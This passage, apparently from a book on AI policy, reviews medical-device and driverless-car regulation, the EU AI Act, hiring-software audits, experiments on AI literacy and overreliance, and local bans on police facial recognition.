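The argument for regulating AI by field of use is weakest for general-purpose chatbots. In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the FDA judges that intent largely by what the maker claims. A program sold to detect strokes in brain scans is therefore a device, but a chatbot that discusses the same patient's symptoms may not be, because its developer sells it as a general assistant and tells users to consult a doctor.

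OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT questions about health. It introduced a health section that could connect to users' medical records, but said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can also consider other evidence of intended use, such as advertising. Regulation by field is still much less effective when a product has no declared field, because it depends mostly on what the developer says the answers are for, even though the harm depends on how people use them.

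Narrower products can also escape regulation. NarxCare uses prescription records to score a patient's opioid risk for doctors and pharmacists. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (2026) reports that it falls outside the definition of a medical device and so avoids review before sale, while more and more patients say they were refused pain treatment because of a high score. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software, provided professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The paper notes that a proprietary score may not allow this, so part of the problem may be how the FDA applies the exemption.

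Some states have regulated the activity instead of the product. Illinois used its power over who may practise a profession to ban AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for office work. California banned chatbots from implying that they hold a medical licence. These laws can apply to a general-purpose chatbot whatever its developer calls it, but someone must still decide when a conversation about sadness counts as therapy.

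### AI as a medical device

Where the FDA's rules do apply, they come closer than any others to what Fry and Tutt wanted. The agency has three main routes to market:

- clearance, for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale;
- De Novo classification, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk;
- premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, which requires the strongest evidence of safety and effectiveness.

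IDx-DR took the De Novo route in 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and determines, without a specialist, whether the patient should see one. The developer tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it. The FDA authorised it for use with a particular camera on adults with diabetes, and excluded some patients, such as those who had already had laser treatment. Tying authorisation to the test conditions reduced the chance that the system would be used on cases outside its training distribution.

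Most AI devices have taken the clearance route, which has lower requirements. For example, the maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans names an older program with the same intended use. The maker then shows that the new program performs about as well and that any technical differences raise no new kind of safety question. It can often do this with stored scans, without a trial on new patients. The older program may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older one.

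The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 in late 2024 and 1,300 by the end of 2025, with about three quarters of them in radiology. Regulation has not stopped medical AI, but a device's presence on the list does not prove that it helps patients. In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 43% of them. Only 22 devices had been tested in a randomised trial. A 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum found that 60 of 950 authorised devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation.

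Software also changes after its release, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. A company might state that it will retrain its program on scans from new hospitals, specify how it will test the result, and promise not to release any version that falls below a set accuracy. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. Nicholson Price had argued for a similarly adaptive approach in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017). He also wanted developers to disclose the information behind their algorithms, so that hospitals and insurers could evaluate them in use.

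Medicine has the most demanding rules for AI in the United States, but more of the AI that affects patients may now fall outside them. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision-support software, which lets more products reach doctors without review.

### Driverless cars and crash reports

The United States regulates cars differently. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. They don't require an automated car to pass a driving test, and no federal rule resembles Tutt's safety-per-mile requirement.

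NHTSA's main tool for automated cars is a 2021 order that requires companies to report crashes. In June 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The reports help investigators notice patterns, but companies don't have to say how many miles their cars drove, so no one can tell from the reports alone whose cars are safer.

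In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The fault was in a fail-safe, since a damaged car should usually pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid $1.5 million to settle with the agency. California licenses driverless cars under its own law, so its regulator was able to take Cruise's cars off the road within weeks of the crash by suspending the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

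A regulator can know exactly which rule an AI system broke and have the power to demand a repair, yet be unable to ensure that the repair works. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and in October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, after one of its cars drove around a stopped bus. Waymo updated its software and in December recalled about 3,000 cars, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update.

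Lawsuits have had more effect than Tutt expected, though slowly. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon while the driver was reaching for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Damages on this scale give manufacturers a strong incentive to make their systems safer, but the verdict came six years after the crash, and Tesla contested it.

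Federal policy has meanwhile focused on removing obstacles to driverless cars. A manufacturer can apply to sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that lack required equipment, such as mirrors, and in 2025 the Department of Transportation promised faster decisions and new standards for cars without manual controls. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case but would also allow many more exempt vehicles. In California, police could not write a traffic ticket for a car with no driver, a smaller gap that Etzioni's first rule had anticipated. Since July 2026, a state law has let them send a notice of the violation to the company.

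### The EU's AI Act

The European Union chose a single law covering AI in nearly every civilian field. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets different duties according to risk. It prohibits a few practices, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, much as Etzioni had proposed. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face no special duties.

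The law's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and here it closely resembles domain regulation. These systems include listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, and design for accuracy and, under Article 14, for human oversight. The details will vary greatly between a hiring program and a heart monitor, so authorities who know each field will still have to judge whether a developer has done enough.

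The Act applies to AI across many fields, but it leaves cars, one of the critics' greatest worries, almost entirely to separate vehicle law. European authorities must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it, and a 2022 regulation sets out how they assess automated driving.

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which a purely sector-based system lacks. Their developers must document the models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These rules apply to the company behind a medical chatbot, but don't require it to show that the medical advice is accurate. The stricter duties for medical devices still depend on the maker's intended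 purpose, as they do in the United States. A horizontal law that relies on the definitions in sector law can therefore have the same gap.

The high-risk duties were to apply to listed uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027, but European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards for compliance. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

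The delay makes practical sense because a duty to be "accurate" means little until someone specifies how to measure accuracy for a given use. But it leaves people without the new protections while companies continue to deploy the systems. The EU has made better progress on liability. Its revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product. A court may presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. That would raise the chance, in the earlier calculation, that a developer has to pay.

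### Audits of hiring software

American cities and states have tried audits, and New York City's law on hiring tools has produced the best evidence of whether companies comply. Since July 2023, an employer that uses software to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates:

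*impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group*

If a program recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the program, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law addresses an important harm but does not cover the critics' concern about competence, because the ratio does not measure whether the program selects good employees. A useless program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group.

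To measure compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and employers decide for themselves whether it assists decisions enough to be covered, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from a noncompliant one.

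Enforcement was weak too. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, and received only two in the law's first two years. Applicants rarely know that a program rejected them, so they have little basis for a complaint. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases of non-compliance, where the department had found one.

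Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required impact assessments for AI in fields such as employment, housing and health care. The state postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices and explanations. The new law takes effect in January 2027. Tutt had warned that state rules would produce "a checkerboard of regulatory efforts", and companies made similar complaints. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could remove state rules without creating the federal agency that Tutt had wanted to take the states' place.

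### Marcus's case for a general agency

Marcus moved away from the sector approach after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023, he and the computer scientist Anka Reuel called in The Economist for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI that would work on both governance and technical safety. The following month he told a US Senate subcommittee that existing agencies could deal with some of the problems, but the country probably also needed a cabinet-level organisation. He wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any company released a system to a hundred million people, and an agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them. He repeated the call for a national agency and international governance in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024).

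This gave government a larger role than the single sentence in the *Rebooting AI* interview did, but it fits the same diagnosis. In 2019, Marcus was writing about systems that were mostly built for a particular task. A chatbot that is unreliable in every field, and available in all of them on the day of its release, has no obvious sector regulator. That breadth is also the main weakness in his comparison with the FDA, because a drug, unlike a chatbot, has a stated use to test. Reviewers could still look for a few severe dangers before release, and the power to recall a system would help with failures they missed.

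Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a licensing agency at the same hearing. Established companies can afford a licence more easily than new competitors, and Marcus warned the senators that badly designed rules might only keep small companies out. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* raises a similar concern about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and adds that certification could become a box-ticking exercise. AI Now had opposed a national AI safety body in 2018, but was now studying the FDA for lessons.

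Shneiderman later became more open to regulating AI by field of use. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (2023), he repeated his proposal for such a board but asked whether the FDA or the financial and communications regulators could do its work instead. He also suggested that accounting firms could audit algorithms and that insurers could guide developers, as they guide builders.

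By October 2026, Congress had not created Marcus's agency. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, but neither can approve a model or order its recall.

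## Teaching the public how AI works

No regulator checks what a general-purpose chatbot tells each user, so users have to decide for themselves whether to believe it. Most of the critics wrote for general readers partly to help them judge this better, but their lessons differed.

Domingos wanted people to know roughly how machine learning works. In *The Master Algorithm*, he compared this to driving, where only mechanics need to understand the engine but every driver has to know what the steering wheel and the brake do. Broussard, in *Artificial Unintelligence*, took readers through programs of her own, including one that used machine learning to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Readers who follow the exercise can see that sex, age and fare are enough for a fairly good prediction, but that the passenger data leave out other facts, such as who was standing near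 a lifeboat when it left.

Marcus and Davis taught readers to judge what the press and companies claim about AI. Shane and Mitchell concentrated on when to rely on AI. Shane recommended using it for narrow tasks, and Mitchell warned against giving it too much autonomy.

Advice on when to rely on AI goes out of date fastest. Neural networks still learn from examples, as they did in 2018. Shane's 2019 statement that AI had about the brainpower of a worm was a useful corrective at the time, but anyone who still relied on it in 2026 would turn down a lot of good help.

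### Six questions for news about AI

Marcus's article *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, adapted from his book with Davis, opens with a 2018 Newsweek headline that robots could now read better than humans and that millions of jobs were at risk. The Microsoft system behind the headline had taken a test in which the passage stated every answer directly. Marcus imagined a story in which Chloe and Alexander go for a walk, he points out a cat, and she goes to pet it. The system could have answered who went for a walk, because the story states it, but not whether Chloe saw the cat, which a reader has to infer.

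The article gives readers six questions to ask about any reported AI success. The table applies them to the September 2026 news that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small games without instructions.

| Question | Answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| What did the system actually do? | It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and solved them efficiently, with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. |
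| How general is the result? | It covers a variety of games, but all of them have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. |
| Can readers try their own examples? | Only in part. Anyone can play ARC Prize's public games, but the score comes from games that it does not publish. |
| If it beat humans, which humans, and by how much? | It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That is not a comparison with expert players. |
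| How far does this go towards genuine AI? | ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had human-level general intelligence. |
| How robust is the system? | With ARC Prize's standard software, the same model scored 62.7%. |

A reader with these answers would know that the result was impressive and how narrow it was. However, many news reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with a score that an earlier model had achieved using different software, and none of the questions addresses that mistake. A seventh question should be whether both systems were tested under the same conditions.

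The questions also mostly help readers find reasons to think less of a result. This was appropriate in 2019, when Marcus and Davis thought the press exaggerated almost every advance, but readers can also underrate AI. Many readers depend on journalists to find the answers because they are often in technical documents.

### From misunderstanding to overtrust

The critics' case for public education amounts to a short argument:

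- People trust AI too much because they misunderstand it.
- Teaching removes the misunderstanding.
- Teaching therefore reduces overtrust.

Misunderstanding is probably not the only reason people follow bad AI advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment in which people could consult a language model on questions that it usually got wrong. People without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly, and those with it only 9%. Paying for correct answers raised accuracy with AI to 16%, recovering 7 of the 18 percentage points lost. Some of the loss therefore came from a lack of effort, which a lesson on neural networks would not obviously fix. The rest may have come from misunderstanding, but the researchers had deliberately chosen a model that gave bad advice, and someone used to a better chatbot might reasonably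 have trusted it.

Testing the argument also requires a way to tell overtrust from ordinary trust. Many experiments ask people for an answer, show them advice from an AI system, and let them answer again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses several measures, including the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

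Suppose someone guesses that a photograph shows 100 people, an AI system estimates 200, and the person then settles on 150. The person's guess moved by 50, and the gap between the first guess and the system's estimate was 100, so the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. This measures how much the person relied on the system, but not whether they should have. They relied on it too much if the photograph actually shows 100 people, and too little if it shows 200.

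*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. People rely on a system appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A lesson that only makes people more suspicious may do more harm than good. If a system is right 90% of the time and its users reject an extra 10 of every 100 suggestions at random, they avoid one wrong answer and lose nine right ones on average.

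### Do people who know more about AI trust it less?

AI literacy usually means knowing how AI works and where it fails, being able to use it well, and understanding its social and ethical effects. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as objective knowledge about AI. Most of the paper's studies measured this knowledge with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. Of 301 people surveyed online, 64% predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more, but the studies mostly found the opposite.

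The table gives the results of five of the seven studies. Its last column gives the estimated share of the variation between people that the test score accounts for, calculated from the reported *t* statistics and degrees of freedom as *t*² ÷ (*t*² + degrees of freedom).

| Participants | Outcome | Change per extra correct answer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Readiness to use AI for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 | 5% |
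| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | −0.10 | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | Interest in AI products and services | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 | 4% |

The effect is consistent but small. A student who got ten more questions right than another would score about half a point lower on the five-point scale. The first of the seven studies compared 27 countries and found the same pattern, although a country's "AI talent" score only roughly indicates what its ordinary citizens know.

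Tully and colleagues think the explanation is that AI looks magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks judging a joke takes a sense of humour may be awed by a program that judges jokes, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. Their seventh study, with 1,006 people, supports this. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, but less keen on it for tasks such as checking facts for a news outlet.

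This supports the critics less than it first appears to. A person can be eager to use AI without trusting it too much, and the studies didn't check whether participants could tell its good answers from its bad ones. In the fifth study, people with lower scores thought AI was less capable and feared it more, yet were more interested in using it. If they misunderstood AI, they did not do so by overestimating its ability. The results are also correlations between what people already knew and what they wanted, so they cannot show how a course would have changed those people.

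In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring overtrust. They had 246 people in the United States answer 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of people working without AI, but they believed they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. The researchers classified 59% of participants as relying heavily on it, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer without further inquiry.

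Participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, were not significantly related to overestimation. Co-author Robin Welsch concluded in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

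However, Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy by asking people to rate themselves. Someone who thinks well of their own abilities might report both a good understanding of AI and a high score on the test, which would produce a correlation even if real knowledge did no harm. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that self-ratings match objective tests poorly. Tully's results and Fernandes's therefore don't conflict, because they concern different things that are both called AI literacy.

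*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests another reason for the overestimation. People normally judge their own skill partly by the quality of what they produce, but a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. Knowing how a neural network learns would not solve this problem, though knowing the subject might. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming appeared better at evaluating an AI system's programming advice, although this too is a correlation.

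### What changes after a lesson

Only experiments that teach some people and not others can test the critics' claim that teaching removes misunderstanding. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) gives the claim some support. Participants who played the part of a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy at 55.2, compared with 51.4 in a control group. The largest gain was in understanding data. But they felt no better able than the control group to recognise persuasion by AI or its influence on them, and the ratings don't show whether they had learned what they thought they had.

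The randomised trial most relevant to the conclusion counts against it. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high-school seniors a text that explained how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. These students and a control group then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Across both groups, students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text may have improved students' understanding, but it did not significantly reduce this rate, and it made them ignore more of the correct suggestions.

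Warnings alone can have a similar effect. In *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, the German research centre TRR 318 describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images using AI advice that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

An experiment on health questions had more encouraging results. People who had seen a short educational animation were less willing than a control group to ask ChatGPT riskier questions (2.4 against 3.1 on a five-point scale) but no less willing to ask low-risk ones. Shane and Mitchell had hoped for this kind of selective caution, although the experiment recorded only what participants said they would do.

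Practice may work better than explanation. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils learned how language models work and fail, then predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

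| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in follow-up questions was large, at 0.8 standard deviations. The difference in scores was about 0.3, and even the trained pupils got little more than half marks. The trained pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. In the control group, pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own did markedly worse than those who kept it, but this was not true of trained pupils.

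The study has several weaknesses as a test of teaching. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability beforehand. 27 more pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and their scores might have changed the result. Two days is too short to show a lasting habit. Still, the study observed behaviour, and the pupils' own ratings of their knowledge and attitudes would have been a poor substitute because they had almost no correlation with the final scores (0.01).

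Together these experiments leave the critics' conclusion unproven. A short lesson can easily make people more cautious about using AI, but it is harder to reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. Longer training does not guarantee success, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of it. Lessons may also need to address how people judge their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their ability relied too little on an AI system, and a tutorial made their self-assessments more accurate.

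### Who needs to know

Public education also shifts responsibility from the companies that make AI to the people who use it. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer can reply that an AI-literate user would have checked it. Many people harmed by AI are not its users. Understanding how Uber's software classified pedestrians would not have saved Elaine Herzberg, and a job applicant gains little from knowing that a hidden program may be biased.

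Companies have reasons to prefer an uninformed public, too, and those that profit when AI seems magical are unreliable teachers of how it works. Tully and colleagues advise businesses that they may benefit from aiming AI products at people who know less about AI, and warn that explaining it could reduce its appeal. The discussion questions in the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) include where marketers should draw the line between exciting customers and misleading them.

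The best reply is that officials, journalists and managers need this knowledge as much as consumers do. Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that people in positions of authority also tended to trust AI too much. An official who asks the six questions before buying a system can protect thousands of people who will never see it. A brief from the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme, STPP (2026), advises public bodies to see through the hype before they weigh AI's benefits and drawbacks, because companies often use "AI" as a marketing term. On this view, literacy supports regulation rather than replacing it, because a regulator has to understand a claim before testing it.

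### Courses, schools and the EU's literacy duty

Governments and universities have adopted this remedy widely. In 2018 the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course meant to teach the basics to 1% of Finns. By 2023 more than a million people worldwide had signed up. The course covers search, probability, machine learning and neural networks, and requires no programming, so it mainly offers the kind of knowledge Domingos wanted to spread. Enrolment figures don't measure whether its graduates rely on AI more wisely.

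Schools later began teaching AI too. Since September 2025, Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year. In the same school year, the United Arab Emirates introduced AI as a subject from kindergarten upwards, and Estonia began giving older pupils AI tools while training their teachers. Evidence on teacher training is thin and consists largely of self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*. They trained 87 university-level educators and examined the 214 chatbots these educators built, along with more than 17,000 messages. They found that the educators tested their chatbots in ways that did not match how other people used them.

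In May 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission published a draft framework of what pupils should know about AI. The OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. It plans to use simulated online tools, which could show how pupils handle AI as well as what they can say about it.

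The EU went furthest by making AI literacy a legal duty. Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, required companies that developed or used AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff working with those systems had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The level required depended on the employees' education and experience, the setting, and the people the system would affect. The duty did not cover the general public, the critics' main audience, but it partly answered the objection about responsibility by making employers provide the training.

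The Commission's guidance made the duty easy to satisfy, because companies needed no certificate and did not have to measure what their employees knew. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that companies no longer have this duty and that it and the member states instead encourage them to train their staff. The Digital Omnibus, which grew out of this proposal, softened Article 4 in July 2026. Even the original wording would have let a company comply by giving its staff an explanatory text like the one in Puppart and Aru's trial.

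## Holding back from deployment

People who doubt that better designs, regulators or public education will make AI trustworthy soon enough can simply choose not to use it. Marcus and Davis ended their 2019 article by saying that society could either keep the existing approach to AI and "greatly restrict what the machines are allowed to do", or change the approach and build machines that understand the world well enough to be safe. "Anything else would be too risky," they wrote. Most of the article argues for changing the approach, with restriction as the fallback.

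Broussard thought some restraint was good judgement. In Jonathan Van Ness' *GC 123 Meredith Broussard Transcript* (2022), she urges people to ask "what is the right tool for the task?" before reaching for a computer. She told New Humanist that computers do mathematical tasks very well, and that people have cleverly turned many other tasks into mathematics, for example by treating a picture as a grid of numbers. But she denied that this can be done with everything. A task that can't be turned into mathematics, or that loses something important when it is, should stay with people.

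The book summary on Meredith Broussard's website mentions limits to what people "can (and should)" do with technology. Better machines may extend what people can do without changing what they should do. A machine can also be the wrong tool because of the conditions where it is used. Her example in the Los Angeles Times was One Laptop per Child, a project to give computers to children in poor countries. When its designers found that many homes had no electricity, they added a hand crank. But some teachers didn't know how to use the laptops in lessons, and schools lacked technical support and lesson plans in local languages.

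### Why restraint fits the diagnosis

Of all the remedies, holding back from deployment follows most directly from the claim that AI is unreliable. It prevents harm whether a system would fail because its training data were too narrow or because it understands nothing, and people cannot overtrust a system that is not in use. Unlike built-in common sense, it requires no new science. It also does not require an attentive overseer, which Uber's test car lacked when it killed Elaine Herzberg.

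Restraint needs someone willing and able to refuse deployment. If hype and competition push companies to release unready systems, as the critics said, those companies are unlikely to hold back on their own. The decision then falls to a city council, a regulator or a large customer.

Holding back also requires deciding how far to restrict a system. Marcus and Davis accepted that deep learning worked well for some jobs, such as tagging photographs, so they did not propose switching off every system. A developer or government can limit a system to certain tasks, places or users, or delay it until it passes a test.

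### Deploying widely and correcting faults in use

Most of the industry took a third course and corrected faults after release, by retraining models, adding filters and connecting the models to search engines and other tools. OpenAI, for example, released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview" and asked users to report bad answers. It calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment". Supporters argue that no laboratory can anticipate everything the public will try, so some faults appear only in real use. They thus accept much of what the critics said about failure outside the training distribution, but their approach uses the public to test the models.

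Whether that is reasonable depends on what each failure costs before the developer corrects it:

*total harm = uses per day × failure rate × days until correction × harm per failure*

If people use a system ten million times a day, a fault affects one use in 100,000, and the developer takes two weeks to correct it, the fault occurs 1,400 times. Those failures would kill 1,400 people if each killed one person, but if each wasted five minutes of someone's time, the total loss would be about 117 hours, which is small for a service of that size.

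Marcus and Davis acknowledged alternatives to holding back from deployment but called them too risky. They were right about uses where a single failure can be fatal, but too sweeping about chatbots that suggest recipes or draft letters. Correcting a system while it is in use works only for faults that someone notices. A user can see that a recipe is absurd, but a job applicant who never hears back cannot report the program that rejected them.

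The two options that Marcus and Davis offered could be combined. Developers added code interpreters and proof checkers to language models that the public was already using. Robotaxi companies restricted their cars to a few districts and expanded as the cars improved.

### Three reasons for holding back

Governments and companies have held AI back for three main reasons, which respond differently to progress:

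- **Unreliability.** The system makes too many mistakes, or mistakes that are too serious. This reason weakens as the system improves.
- **Misuse.** The system works well enough for someone to do harm with it. Improvement often makes this worse.
- **Capability.** The system could do severe damage if its safeguards failed or it acted outside its instructions. This reason also grows stronger as the system improves, unless control over it improves as fast.

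The critics' diagnosis directly supports a ban only until the system becomes reliable. Someone worried about misuse may want to keep the same ban after that, because the system now works. Supporters of a ban on facial recognition have disagreed on this point.

### Limits on facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the decision to a 2014 error by a licence-plate reader, which mistook Denise Green's car for a stolen one. Six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint, and the city spent $500,000 settling the lawsuits. Officials came to see the reader's flaws as part of a wider potential for abuse. Brian Hofer, who chaired neighbouring Oakland's privacy commission, had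 the opposite worry, that facial recognition would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance."

In 2023 the assembly of Anchorage, Alaska, voted 10–1 for a similar ban. Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* quotes assembly member Joey Sweet giving the critics' reason: "Facial recognition technology doesn't work."

Many early bans relied on that reason. Oakland's ordinance warned that mistaken identity could lead to false imprisonment, and Jackson, Mississippi, cited higher error rates for people who are not white. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, argues that lawmakers can end such bans once they consider the technology accurate enough. Several soon did. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) counts about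 two dozen state and local restrictions between 2019 and 2021 and describes how rising crime, vendor lobbying and better federal test results turned some lawmakers against them. New Orleans kept part of its ban, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

| Place | Original limit | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Near-total ban on police use, 2020 | Exception for child sex crimes, 2021 |
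| Virginia | Ban on use by local police, 2021 | Replaced in July 2022 by accuracy rules |
| New Orleans | Ban on police use, in effect from 2021 | Use allowed from 2022 for 39 violent crimes, with a judge's approval |
| California | Three-year moratorium, covering police body cameras | Lapsed in January 2023 |

Virginia's new law addressed the complaint about accuracy most directly. Police may use only facial recognition software that is at least 98% accurate in a test by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, with little variation between demographic groups. They can't use a match as probable cause for a warrant.

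A high test score doesn't show how many innocent people a search will pick out, because even a tiny error rate adds up over millions of comparisons, as it did when Amazon's system wrongly matched members of Congress to arrest photographs. Test images may also be clearer than those from a shop's security camera. Washington State's law deals with this second problem better, because it requires agencies to test the software in the conditions where they will use it.

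The errors have had serious consequences in Detroit. Morales and Gutierrez (2026) recall in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* that Robert Williams spent 30 hours in jail there after a false match. Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, while she was getting her daughters ready for school. These cases involved overtrust as well as inaccuracy, since the police could have investigated further before making an arrest.

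Detroit's experience influenced Milwaukee. In February 2026, a city commission learned that Milwaukee's police were asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them and had no internal rules for doing so. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that residents testified for more than three hours and that a commissioner cited a $300,000 settlement in Detroit as evidence of the risk to taxpayers. The next day the police announced a moratorium. They said they still believed in the technology but valued public trust more, so they held back without accepting that the system was unreliable.

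Police can also get around a ban by having others run the searches. San Francisco's law did not stop companies or individuals from using facial recognition and passing the results to police. New Orleans police had used facial recognition for years when they weren't allowed to, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), an opinion article, argues that San Francisco's ban has become ineffective, partly because voters expanded police surveillance powers in March 2024.

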